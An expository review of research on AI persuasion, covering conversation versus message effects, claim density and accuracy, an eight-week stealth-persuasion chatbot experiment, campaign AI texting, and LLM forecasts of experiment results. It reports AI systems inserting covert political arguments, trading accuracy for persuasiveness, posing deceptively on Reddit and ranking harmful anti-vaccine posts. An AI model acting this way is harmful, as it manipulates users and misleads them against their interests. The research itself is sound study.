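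A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved people by 6.9 points and the conversation by 3.6 more. With both models, the conversation was about 50% more persuasive than the message.

The conversation's advantage over the single message didn't last. Among participants who came back a month later, the effect of the GPT-4o conversation had fallen from 8.8 points to 3.2, and the effect of the message from 6.1 to 3.0. The 3.0 figure is uncertain, with an interval from 1.5 to 4.5, but there was little sign that the conversation had a larger lasting effect. A campaign with a month to go before polling day might do nearly as well with a short AI-written message, and it is much easier to get people to read a message than to have a conversation with an AI.

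Seven exchanges contain far more than 200 words, so the immediate gain in persuasion could have come from the additional material rather than from the back-and-forth of conversation.

### The volume of information

Hackenburg and colleagues directly tested the importance of volume in their 2026 contests between AI and elite debaters. In the first contest, the AI wrote 294 words per reply and began answering in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The AI therefore had much greater throughput, the amount of text a persuader can produce in a given time.

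In the next experiment, the researchers randomly assigned some participants to an AI whose replies were held to roughly human speed and length. Models follow word limits only loosely, so the researchers reset the limit every day to bring the AI's overall average in line with the debaters'. If E is the debaters' average length, M the AI's average so far and p the share of planned conversations already completed, the next day's limit is (E − pM) ÷ (1 − p). For example, if E is 51 words and the AI has averaged 57 over the first half of the conversations, the next limit is (51 − 28.5) ÷ 0.5 = 45 words. The AI's replies ended up averaging 55 words and arrived after a delay of 92 seconds.

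Restricting the length and speed of the AI's replies reduced its effect by 4.2 points and eliminated its lead over the coached debaters (difference 0.0 points, confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The conversations had almost as many exchanges as before, so the drop was not simply due to participants losing patience. Because assignment was random, this is good evidence that throughput causes much of the AI's advantage. The effects of length and speed can't be separated because both changed together. Long, instant replies may also persuade partly by giving people less opportunity to think of counterarguments.

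The researchers favour an explanation based on claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. The restriction cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. It also lowered participants' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were by nearly 12 points each, while ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood fell by only 6 or 7.

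The researchers then plotted the average number of claims against the average persuasive effect for 13 groups of conversations, some with people and some with AI. A line fitted to the points accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). The number of claims is on a logarithmic scale, so the line predicts the same gain from doubling 6 claims to 12 as from doubling 12 to 24. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they could no longer detect a difference in persuasive effect between AI and human persuaders.

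The close fit does not prove that each extra claim adds persuasion, because nobody randomly varied the number of claims while keeping everything else the same. The groups with more claims also had longer replies and often a different kind of persuader. In an equation that included both claims and words, claims had the stronger link with persuasion. This supports the explanation that claims matter, though the effects of two quantities that rise together are hard to separate. The 13 points are also group averages, which hide most of the differences between people, so a high R² is a poor guide to how one person would react to one more fact.

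Some results fit the explanation badly. Coaching raised the number of claims debaters made by 54 per cent, or about 1.6 per conversation, but did not make them significantly more persuasive. The coached debaters therefore made between 4 and 5 claims per conversation, yet they tied with a restricted AI that made 12. The third experiment in the *Science* study, which varied the instruction at random, also contains exceptions.

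| Instruction | Claims per conversation | Effect compared with plain instruction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and evidence | 21.8 | +2.8 |
| Parliamentary debate | 12.8 | +1.2 |
| Free choice of strategies | 12.4 | +1.9 |
| Other people agree | 12.0 | −0.9 |
| Storytelling | 6.9 | −0.8 |
| Plain instruction | 4.3 | 0 |
| Deep canvassing | 2.4 | −3.5 |
| Moral reframing | 2.1 | −1.8 |

The extremes are as expected, but telling people that others agree produced nearly three times as many claims as the plain instruction and was slightly less persuasive. The kind of claim must therefore matter as well as the number. Across all the conditions in the *Science* study, claim density accounted for 44 per cent of the explainable variation in persuasive effect, much less than one might expect from the 0.89.

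If more claims do cause more persuasion, they could do so in several ways. Each claim could add a little, a longer list could be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular listener, or people could treat a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing its contents. Hackenburg and colleagues say they cannot distinguish between these possibilities with their data. The difference matters for protecting people from false arguments, because refuting a single false claim would help most if that claim had been decisive, and very little if the listener had only been impressed by the length of the list.

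Another possible explanation is that models persuade through a sympathetic tone. Dönmez and Falenska (2025), in *I understand your perspective*, had three older models answer posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Nearly every AI reply expressed trust in the poster, which was uncommon in the human replies that had succeeded. Crowdworkers thought the AI reply more likely to change the poster's mind in 83 per cent of comparisons, but the study did not measure whether the AI replies changed anyone's opinion. The poor results of deep canvassing, the instruction most focused on the listener, also suggest that a sympathetic tone is not the main cause.

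### Persuasion and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the claims in the *Science* study. The model extracted 466,769 claims, and a version with web search rated each one for accuracy from 0 to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81 per cent of the claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate.

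The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time when instructed to use facts and evidence, and 78 per cent of the time under other instructions. Overall, it was about 13 percentage points less accurate than the August 2024 version, which was less persuasive. Selection by the reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by 2 percentage points. Imitation training raised accuracy by 5 percentage points but added almost no persuasiveness.

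The researchers also estimated what someone could achieve by combining the best model, training, instruction and personalisation. They used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations it predicted would be most persuasive. These moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation, and moved those who started opposed by 26.1 points. They contained an average of 22.5 claims each, compared with 5.6, and 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent.

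The research does not show that falsehoods persuade better than facts. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to make up information, its persuasive effect did not rise, and may have fallen slightly. This was a weak test, because the instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across the rest of the study, though, conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute's account of the research, suggests that a model pushed to supply more and more facts may run out of reliable ones and use weaker material.

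If so, the trade-off is a tendency that developers might be able to reduce. In the 2026 contests, accuracy varied widely between AI models, and some were more accurate on average than the human persuaders.

Developers cannot count on listeners to push them towards accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants in those contests whether their partner had lied or made things up. The answers were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate, with a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Participants were as likely to feel that they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones, and both kinds were about equally associated with persuasion. The researchers did not ask people to judge claims one by one, and people with more at stake might have looked a few of them up. But participants did not visibly penalise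 persuaders for inaccuracy, so the accuracy of what they heard depended on whoever had trained and instructed the model.

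## Why persuasion shrinks in ordinary use

In the experiments described so far, researchers paid people to discuss an assigned topic. Most people who open a chatbot want help with something else, such as a recipe or a spreadsheet. Whoever controls the chatbot could still attempt stealth persuasion, slipping arguments into ordinary responses without telling the user. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Those claims were easy to notice, but users might miss a subtler attempt.

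*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested subtle persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes.

### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

The researchers built a platform that resembled ChatGPT and ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. To make the platform familiar, they paid registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for four weeks for tasks such as planning trips. Participants could also import a summary of their preferences from the AI they already used. Their average trust in the platform rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

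Software then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, a stealth group of 1,422 used a chatbot that had hidden instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income (UBI), meaning regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. The chatbot could raise UBI at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally, for instance when the user was already talking about jobs or taxes. A control group of 1,106 and a third group of 632 used the same chatbot without these instructions. In the final survey, the third group had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view of UBI. The other two groups had a final conversation about autumn instead.

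The researchers expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to encounter UBI at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the platform's daily news digest and put suggested topics about money on its home page for all three groups. Exposure rose to 60 per cent by the end, although UBI still came up in only about 3.4 per cent of the stealth group's conversations.

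| Shift towards the side the chatbot argued | Eight weeks of stealth | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Percentage points on a yes-or-no item | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The yes-or-no item asked about a UBI of $1,500 a month, and the researchers counted neutral answers as opposition. On that item, the stealth effect was too small to distinguish from zero. On the full scale, it just reached statistical significance in a one-sided test for movement in the intended direction. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks showed no sign that the effect was growing.

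### Too few openings, and too little said

A chatbot that has to persuade inconspicuously must wait for users to raise a suitable subject. Velez and colleagues chose universal basic income partly because it is relevant to many everyday conversations. Money and work came up in 4.5 per cent of conversations on the platform and economic problems in 1.8 per cent, compared with 0.7 per cent for the war in Iran, 0.3 per cent for immigration and 0.04 per cent for abortion. At that rate, a user who has ten conversations a week would mention abortion about once every five years on average.

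Elections are also a rare subject. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, elections or voting accounted for about 0.51 per cent of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, only weeks before the midterms. Requests for advice on how to vote accounted for about 0.01 per cent.

However, the shortage of openings explains only part of the gap between 0.034 and 0.36. Among people who completed the final survey, the hidden instructions raised the share who had heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points. If the instructions had no effect on people who never heard the argument, the effect on those who did was 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations. Lack of exposure therefore accounts for roughly a factor of two, and the overt conversation still moved people about five times as much as the hidden instructions moved those who heard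 the argument.

One likely reason is that the mentions of UBI were brief. The sentences that named it totalled 54 words in a typical stealth conversation and 212 in a typical overt one. A chatbot that is helping someone compare car loans can mention UBI in passing, but it can't supply the densely packed facts that made models persuasive in earlier experiments. Hearing more of these brief mentions didn't seem to change people's views more. The researchers used each person's earlier chats to predict how many openings they would give the chatbot to bring up UBI. The third with the most predicted openings went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their views moved no further.

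Some of the effect may also have worn off before it was measured. The overt conversation took place during the final survey, whereas a stealth mention could have been weeks old. The stealth effect was 0.10 standard deviations among people who had an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.06 among those who had one in the week before. People who talk about money just before a survey may differ from others, so this is only weak evidence that the effect faded.

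The models were able to persuade people. In a separate test with 1,000 people before the launch, a single conversation about UBI moved views by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude. In another test, during the familiarisation period, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot and secretly instructed it to present social media favourably to some of them. Those participants' views moved by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the UBI effect in ordinary use, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. Hidden persuasion can therefore work fairly well when the user has a reason to discuss the subject at length.

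A company could create more openings by letting its chatbot change the subject or argue harder, but users would be more likely to notice. Even with the restrained instructions, the stealth group rated the chatbot slightly higher (about 0.13 standard deviations) for bias and for trying to persuade them. They were also a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that manipulation has a commercial cost. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on attitudes because it relies on what people said they would do. They didn't use the chatbot less during the experiment, though the researchers were paying them $4 for every week in which they had at least ten conversations.

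### What one quiet issue cannot show

Politicians give UBI little attention, and many Americans have no settled view of it. Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election. That seems likely, since chatbots that discussed Harris and Trump with American voters moved them less than chatbots moved voters elsewhere.

The experiment is weaker evidence about a chatbot with a general slant. A provider that wanted to favour one party could slant the chatbot's answers on tax, crime, schools and foreign news, which would give it many more opportunities than promoting a single policy. Politics, public policy and social issues together came up in about 5.75 per cent of Claude's American conversations. The researchers reply that a broad slant would also give outside auditors more chances to detect it. Auditors could ask the chatbot the same questions repeatedly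 and look for a change, though this would help only if somebody carried out such audits.

Other design choices may have kept the effect low. The researchers used only hidden instructions, so they didn't test post-training for persuasion or a search tool that favoured biased sources. Participants had used the chatbot for a month, whereas some people have used theirs for years. The consent form had also warned participants that they might see persuasive material. The researchers cancelled a second survey planned for four weeks later because the first effect was so small, so nobody knows whether the shift lasted.

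The sample may also be unusual. The researchers emailed 4.97 million voters and enrolled 4,423, or fewer than 1 in 1,000. Participants were more Democratic and more likely to vote than registered voters in general.

### Persuasive techniques without an instruction

The shortage of openings is a problem for someone with a fixed topic to promote. But on subjects that users raise, such as their health or work, chatbots use persuasive techniques without being told to. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) examined how often this happens in five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

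Researchers took 40 popular posts from Reddit forums on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations, and turned each into a question. A model then played users with 15 styles, from argumentative to emotional, in 6,000 simulated conversations. Another model labelled the AI replies using a list of 40 persuasive techniques. At least one technique appeared in 7,654 of the 7,657 replies written without an instruction to persuade, compared with 63.4 per cent of 372 popular human comments on the same Reddit posts.

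The figure is near-universal largely because the list of techniques is broad. The most common technique, found in 68.9 per cent of the AI replies, was a "logical appeal", and it is hard to answer a question helpfully without giving reasons. The list also includes encouragement, which appeared in 53.1 per cent of replies about mental health, compared with 19.6 per cent overall. A person who asks how to cope with depression would probably welcome encouragement. Longer replies also have more room for a technique, whatever their purpose.

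The audit by Poungpeth and colleagues shows that ordinary answers already have the form of persuasion. A developer who wanted to steer users could therefore change which conclusion the chatbot's reasons supported without making it sound different. This similarity also makes monitoring harder, because a filter that looked for persuasive techniques would flag almost every reply. The audit did not measure whether any of these replies changed a real person's mind, or whether the models favoured one side.

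### From an invitation to a changed mind

A campaign that doesn't control a popular chatbot has to persuade people to talk to its own. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that persuasiveness is the easy part and that getting hold of people's attention is harder. A rough calculation for 100,000 voters shows how much harder:

voters still moved = voters invited × share who enter a conversation × immediate effect × fraction of the effect that lasts

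All the inputs here are assumptions taken from small tests by Chen and colleagues. They ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot. It reached 8,253 users and led to 73 conversations in which the user wrote at least two messages, a rate of 0.88 per cent. In their survey experiment on college fees for immigrants, persuasion raised support by about 13 points immediately. A month later support was still about 5 points higher, so about 38 per cent of the effect remained.

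If 100,000 voters saw the advertisement, 880 would enter a conversation. An effect of 13 points would add 114 supporters, and 44 of them would remain after a month. The other rows of the table change one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Enter a conversation | Immediate effect (points) | Lasts a month | Supporters gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.88% | 13 | 38% | 44 |
| Stronger persuader | 0.88% | 21 | 38% | 71 |
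| No fading | 0.88% | 13 | 100% | 114 |
| More people enter | 10% | 13 | 38% | 500 |
| Everyone enters | 100% | 13 | 38% | 5,000 |

The campaign would gain 2.6 times as many supporters as in the starting case if the effect never faded, but 114 times as many if every voter entered a conversation. The main limit is therefore that so few voters enter one, and a better model does little to change that.

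The calculation probably overstates the campaign's effectiveness in one respect, because it assumes that people who click on an advertisement are as easy to persuade as paid survey participants. But Chen and colleagues found from the transcripts that the survey participants engaged more willingly. However, the figures come from an older Claude model, and newer ones have larger immediate effects.

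A company that already runs a popular chatbot does not have to invite people to talk, because its users come to it for their own reasons. If the 1-point stealth effect were real and applied to 100,000 users, it would gain 1,000 supporters, compared with 44 in the starting case. The confidence interval runs from a loss of 1,600 to a gain of 3,700, so the gain is only a possibility. Still, a tiny effect on every user could matter more than a large effect on the few people who accept an invitation.

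### The cost per persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues also produced the primary estimate of the cost of AI persuasion when a campaign has to pay for people's attention. They divided the cost of a conversation by its lasting effect of 5 percentage points, or 5 extra supporters per 100 conversations.

| Method | Cost of reaching one person | Assumed lasting effect (points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
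|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, recruited through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement without payment | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| YouTube video advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |

Running the model cost only about 5 cents per conversation. Nearly all of the rest went on finding people and persuading them to start.

The comparison with advertising depends on an adjustment that the researchers made only to the advertising effect. People in a survey experiment have to watch the video carefully, so its effect there overstates its effect on YouTube. The researchers asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the effect would remain. Their answers ranged from 1 to 60 per cent, with a median of 14. To be cautious about advertising, the researchers used the lowest answer, which cut the effect from 5 points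 to 0.05, but they left the chatbot's effect at its full survey value.

With the median answer, the advertisement would have a lasting effect of 0.7 points and cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot. Cutting the chatbot's effect by the same proportion would raise its lowest cost from $48 to about $340. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions treat the two methods differently and describe the exercise as setting bounds. The $48 to $74 range is therefore weak evidence that chatbots are cheaper than advertising.

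The chatbot methods would also be hard to expand. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for about 5,500 votes if they all took part. Showing the $1 advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce an estimated 57,000 votes. The second figure may be too high because the test advertisement came from a university, and people tend to respond more readily to universities than to other organisations.

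### Texts and advertisements in the 2026 midterms

Some American campaigns openly used conversational AI in the November 2026 midterm elections, mostly by text message. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) explains that a person usually writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. It can answer questions in the candidate's style and record what the voter cares about. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in West Virginia, who called himself "personally pretty against AI" but adopted the chatbots as another way to make voters feel heard.

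Vector Political, which sells these systems, told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, a rate of 0.8 to 1.2 per cent. This is close to the 0.88 per cent from the Meta advertisement, although the audiences and definitions of a conversation differ. The firm also said that 5 to 10 per cent of people respond. That figure is higher presumably because many replies go no further, and perhaps also because some voters received several texts. According to Tadepalli, one campaign had a lower response rate of 1.7 per cent, and only 10 to 20 per cent of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more.

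None of these figures measures persuasion. A voter who exchanges 30 messages with a chatbot may already have been a supporter or may just be chatting for fun. Neither the companies nor the campaigns have reported a comparison with a randomly chosen control group.

Campaigns spent $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times the amount in the 2024 elections (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). The multiple is so large because campaigns had spent only about $60,000 or less in 2024, on these figures. The Wesleyan Media Project had identified at least 164 such advertisements by early September (2026, *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*). By mid-October its count had reached 220, and campaigns had spent at least $137 million on them (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers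 Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*). More than 70 per cent of the AI videos did not disclose that AI had helped to make them (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*).

These sums measure how much campaigns paid to promote the advertisements, not whether anyone changed a vote. They also provide little evidence about conversational persuasion, because viewers can't talk to these advertisements, even though they may contain an AI-generated crowd or voice.

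### The missing effect and its possible explanations

Tadepalli argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency had access to superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible by now, and they aren't. Republican groups paid for about 90 per cent of the AI-made advertising, so he reasons that if it had been changing minds, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. He also notes that AI texting got a poor response and that most covert foreign campaigns failed to find an audience. He thinks AI persuades better in studies because participants volunteer their attention and tend to trust it, whereas a canvasser has to stop people from closing the door.

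The polling evidence is the weakest part of this argument. Polls can be wrong for many reasons, and Republicans might have done worse without the advertisements. A four-point error would also hide a one-point effect in either direction. The texting figures are stronger evidence because they show directly how few people enter a conversation.

Adoption is also recent. Convos, another texting company, launched in 2025 and worked with 10 campaigns that year. It told NPR in July 2026 that it had reached roughly half of its target of more than 100 campaigns. We can't tell what effect the technology will have once campaigns have had practice with it from an election in which most had barely begun to use it.

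Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also suggests that experiments may underestimate what models can do, because research lags behind the newest models and ethical rules prevent researchers from letting them lie freely. Researchers in Zurich did not follow those rules when they secretly ran AI accounts, some posing as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor, on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts appear to have changed more minds than 98 per cent of human users, whereas raters working for OpenAI had placed GPT-4o's arguments at around the 78th percentile. The two figures measure different things, and the accounts did not have to win an audience because people on that forum ask for counterarguments. Linch nevertheless gives more weight to the lack of visible effects and puts current AI between an average person and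 an average professional across all forms of persuasion.

Small effects are also very hard to detect. The stealth experiment had 2,566 participants and a standard error of 1.36 points on the yes-or-no item. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of 1 point would require a standard error of about 0.36 points, and therefore roughly 37,000 people. The effect of texting would be even harder to detect. If 0.88 per cent of voters who get a text enter a conversation, and each conversation has an effect of 13 points, the average effect on everyone who gets a text is 0.11 points. Detecting that would take nearly 3 million survey responses.

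Much of Tadepalli's point still holds after this reply, because an effect that takes millions of responses to detect will decide only very close elections. The reply does point to a better test, in which a campaign waits until a voter replies, then randomly assigns them either the persuasive chatbot or one that only answers practical questions about voting. This would measure the conversation's effect on people who chose to have it, excluding the 99 per cent who ignored the text.

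## Predicting how people respond and how events turn out

Detecting a small persuasive effect in the field can take millions of survey responses. A model that predicted the effect beforehand would save a campaign or a propagandist much of that expense. Researchers have tested two ways of getting such predictions. In the first, they give a language model the roles of many different people and compare the answers. In the second, they describe a planned study to the model and ask how large the effect will be.

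### Simulated respondents

Suppose a health agency wants to know whether a message about whooping cough will make parents more willing to vaccinate their children. To test the message on simulated respondents, the agency writes profiles that match the population, such as a 34-year-old Republican mother in Ohio who left school at 18. It gives the model each profile with the message and a survey question, records the answer, and then repeats the process with a neutral text in place of the message. If the simulated parents average 71 out of 100 for willingness after the message and 66 after the neutral text, the predicted effect is 5 points.

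Because only the difference between the two averages counts, the method can tolerate some errors about people. The model might make every parent 10 points too keen on vaccines, so that real parents would average 61 and 56 rather than 71 and 66. The agency would badly misjudge public opinion, but it would still be right about the message's effect, because the gap is 5 points either way. The prediction fails only if the model's error differs between the two conditions.

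In a 2026 *Nature* study, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested this method on 70 preregistered survey experiments, which measured 469 effects in nationally representative American samples totalling 119,330 participants. GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. An earlier version of the work, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, covered 476 effects, with a correlation of 0.85.

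Correlations stayed high for experiments that nobody had published or posted by the time GPT-4's training data ended. In the earlier version, the correlation for unpublished studies was 0.90, so remembering published results is unlikely to be the main reason GPT-4 did well.

The predictions correlated less strongly with the 606 effects measured in 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that test many messages or programmes at once. The correlations were still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. They may have been lower because the treatments in a megastudy usually share a goal and differ less from one another, which makes them harder to rank. If so, the megastudy results are the better guide for an agency choosing among ten drafts of the same appeal.

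According to Bickley, the study also found that GPT-4's predictions combined with human forecasts were more accurate than either alone. Accuracy was broadly similar across demographic groups, but somewhat higher for white and Republican samples.

### The right order and the wrong size

GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. Predictions can overstate effects this much and still correlate almost perfectly with the results.

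| Message | Real effect (points) | Forecast | Half the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice from a doctor | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| News of a local outbreak | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| A parent's story | 4 | 8 | 4 |

The forecasts have a 0.99 correlation with the real effects, and an agency that relied on them would choose the best message. But their average error is 2.7 points, which is larger than the 2.3-point error from predicting that no message would have any effect.

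Halving the forecasts cuts the average error to less than 0.2 points. But the agency needs results from similar experiments with real people to know that it should halve them, and the amount of exaggeration may vary by topic.

An exaggerated forecast can also lead an agency to run too small a trial. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, a trial needs about 153 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an 8-point effect, and about 613 for the same chance of detecting the real 4-point effect. An agency that believed the forecast and recruited 153 per group would have only a 29 per cent chance of detecting the real effect, and might discard its best message.

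### Selecting harmful messages

Exaggerated effect sizes offer no protection against misuse, because someone choosing among ready-made falsehoods needs only the ranking. Ashokkumar and colleagues examined bias and misuse as risks of the method, including its use to select posts against COVID vaccines. Bickley argues that safeguards should cover ranking and targeting as well as writing, because a model may rank posts that it would refuse to write.

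Even a mediocre ranking of posts by predicted effect would be useful to an anti-vaccine campaigner. Suppose the campaigner has 100 posts that lower willingness to be vaccinated by 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point between posts. If both forecasts and effects follow a bell curve, the highest of the 100 forecasts will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. The post with that forecast is then expected to lower willingness by 1 + 2.5r points, where r is the correlation between forecasts and real effects. With a correlation of 0.4, that is 2 points, twice the average for a post chosen at random. With a correlation of 0.8, it is 3 points.

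The campaigner must still get people to read the post. But no single company can prevent the selection step, because Ashokkumar and colleagues also found high correlations with prominent open models, which people can run on their own computers.

### Asking for the effect directly

The second method uses a study's plan instead of simulated people. Economists who preregister a study describe its participants, procedures and measurements in advance. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models these plans and asked them to forecast the results.

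Two models first turned each plan into precise questions, without access to the finished paper. One question was how much a set of pricing schemes would change the probability that a shop visitor bought something. The forecasting model then used the plan and the question to predict the effect and give a range that should contain the result 80 per cent of the time. Vivalt converted the forecasts to standard deviations and compared them with the effects in the paper.

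The process began with 14,103 questions, but most did not correspond to one specific number in the published results. The main sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers that first appeared in 2026. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, has a knowledge cutoff at the end of April, so Vivalt tested it only on the 862 questions from 21 papers released since May.

GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or about 1.3 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25. An error that small would be unimpressive if nearly all the true effects were close to zero, so Vivalt compared the forecasts with simple alternatives.

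| Forecasting method | Median error (SD) | Mean error (SD) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 | 0.098 | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.035 |
| Zero every time | not given | not given | 0.040 |

GPT-6 Astra's squared error was 47 per cent lower than that of always predicting zero. Its mean error was nearly twice its median error because its predictions for a few papers were far off. Some of the error comes from the studies themselves, which estimate effects from samples of people. Where Vivalt could subtract this sampling error, the model's mean squared error was 0.015, compared with 0.032 for predicting the average of the other papers.

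Vivalt also used an older collection of development studies to test how well past trials of a programme predict the next one. The pooled average of the past trials differed from the next result by a median of 0.093 standard deviations. This shows how poorly one trial can predict another, but it doesn't prove that a model beats a review of the evidence, because the programmes were different.

These forecasts show no sign of the twofold exaggeration in the GPT-4 simulations. The line relating GPT-6 Astra's forecasts to the results had a slope of 0.86, where 1 would mean the two rose at the same rate. The improvement could come from the newer models, the direct question or the kind of study, since all three differ between the two projects. GPT-6 Astra was only slightly more accurate than the older Claude Opus 4.6, so the latest model is not essential.

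The models also gave useful estimates of their own uncertainty. For five of the six models, the 80 per cent ranges contained between 75 and 83 per cent of the results, and errors were larger where the ranges were wider. A government could run trials where the range is wide and save money by skipping them where it is narrow.

These findings hold only if the models had no access to the results they were forecasting. Vivalt used only papers released after each model's cutoff, turned off web access, and searched for earlier disclosures in talks, abstracts and news stories. Vivalt also told the models to report any result they recalled. They reported none for the papers in the study, although they did for some papers that Vivalt had excluded because of earlier disclosures. Finally, Vivalt removed the papers each model had forecast best, up to half of the sample, reasoning that leaked results would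 be concentrated there. The models still beat the average of the remaining papers. Some results may still have leaked, but leaks would have to be widespread to explain the models' performance.

A bigger concern is that Vivalt chose studies with detailed plans, and these may be the easiest to forecast. Forecast errors tended to be smaller when the plans were longer. Someone designing a fraud could also describe it at length, but the study tested ordinary economic programmes, so it gives no direct evidence about how well models would forecast a fraud's success.

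### Individuals and groups

Developers can improve simulated respondents by training a model on what people did in earlier experiments. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues assembled 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments and used them to train Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model. On studies it had not seen, the trained model's predicted spread of answers was 26 or 36 per cent closer to the real one than the untrained model's, depending on the version of the paper. This doesn't show that the trained model would beat a much larger one. The data from the experiments were all public, so an influence operation could collect them too.

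Predicting people's average response is easier than predicting a particular person's. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports that digital twins, which are simulations of real individuals, do not yet reproduce the views of the people they represent.

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, found a similar limit when they repeated three foreign-policy experiments with GPT-4o in place of people. They checked 108 combinations of personal traits and treatments to see whether the traits affected how strongly people reacted. In 91 of these, neither the simulation nor the human data showed a clear difference. In the other 17, only one of them did. A propagandist who used this simulation to decide which person should get which message would have done little better than guessing, though GPT-4o is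 now an old model.

Zhu and colleagues mainly wanted to predict what happens when people decide together. The original experiments had 406 groups of equals and 365 groups with a leader and advisers. The researchers replaced each participant with a GPT-4o agent that had a personal profile. In each round, the agents read the shared chat and either posted a message or passed. At the end, each agent privately recorded a decision. The group's decision was the median answer in groups of equals and the leader's answer in the other groups.

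One experiment tested whether people take more risks when a choice is described in terms of lives lost instead of lives saved. Another tested whether they see more hostile intent in a military incident when more people die. The third tested whether they think less of a proposal when it comes from an adversary. Each experiment covered two kinds of group, and the simulated effect went in the same direction as the human effect in five of the six comparisons.

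Six comparisons are very few, and random guessing would get at least five right 11 per cent of the time. The human experiments date from 2022, so GPT-4o may have learned about them in training. The effect of describing losses is also one of the best-known findings in psychology.

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether simulations add anything once researchers have some human data. In the experiments on individuals, they used a quarter of the human sample to correct the simulated results. The best combination had an average error of 0.085, compared with 0.086 for the same human data alone. When the human sample overrepresented some kinds of people, adding the simulation made the estimate worse on average. On this evidence, simulated groups may help researchers choose which experiment to run, but they are a poor replacement for the experiment itself. Simulating much larger populations, in which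 behaviour spreads from person to person, raises further problems.

### The Brier score

Forecasts of events need a different measure, because an event such as an election happens only once and has no control group. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better.

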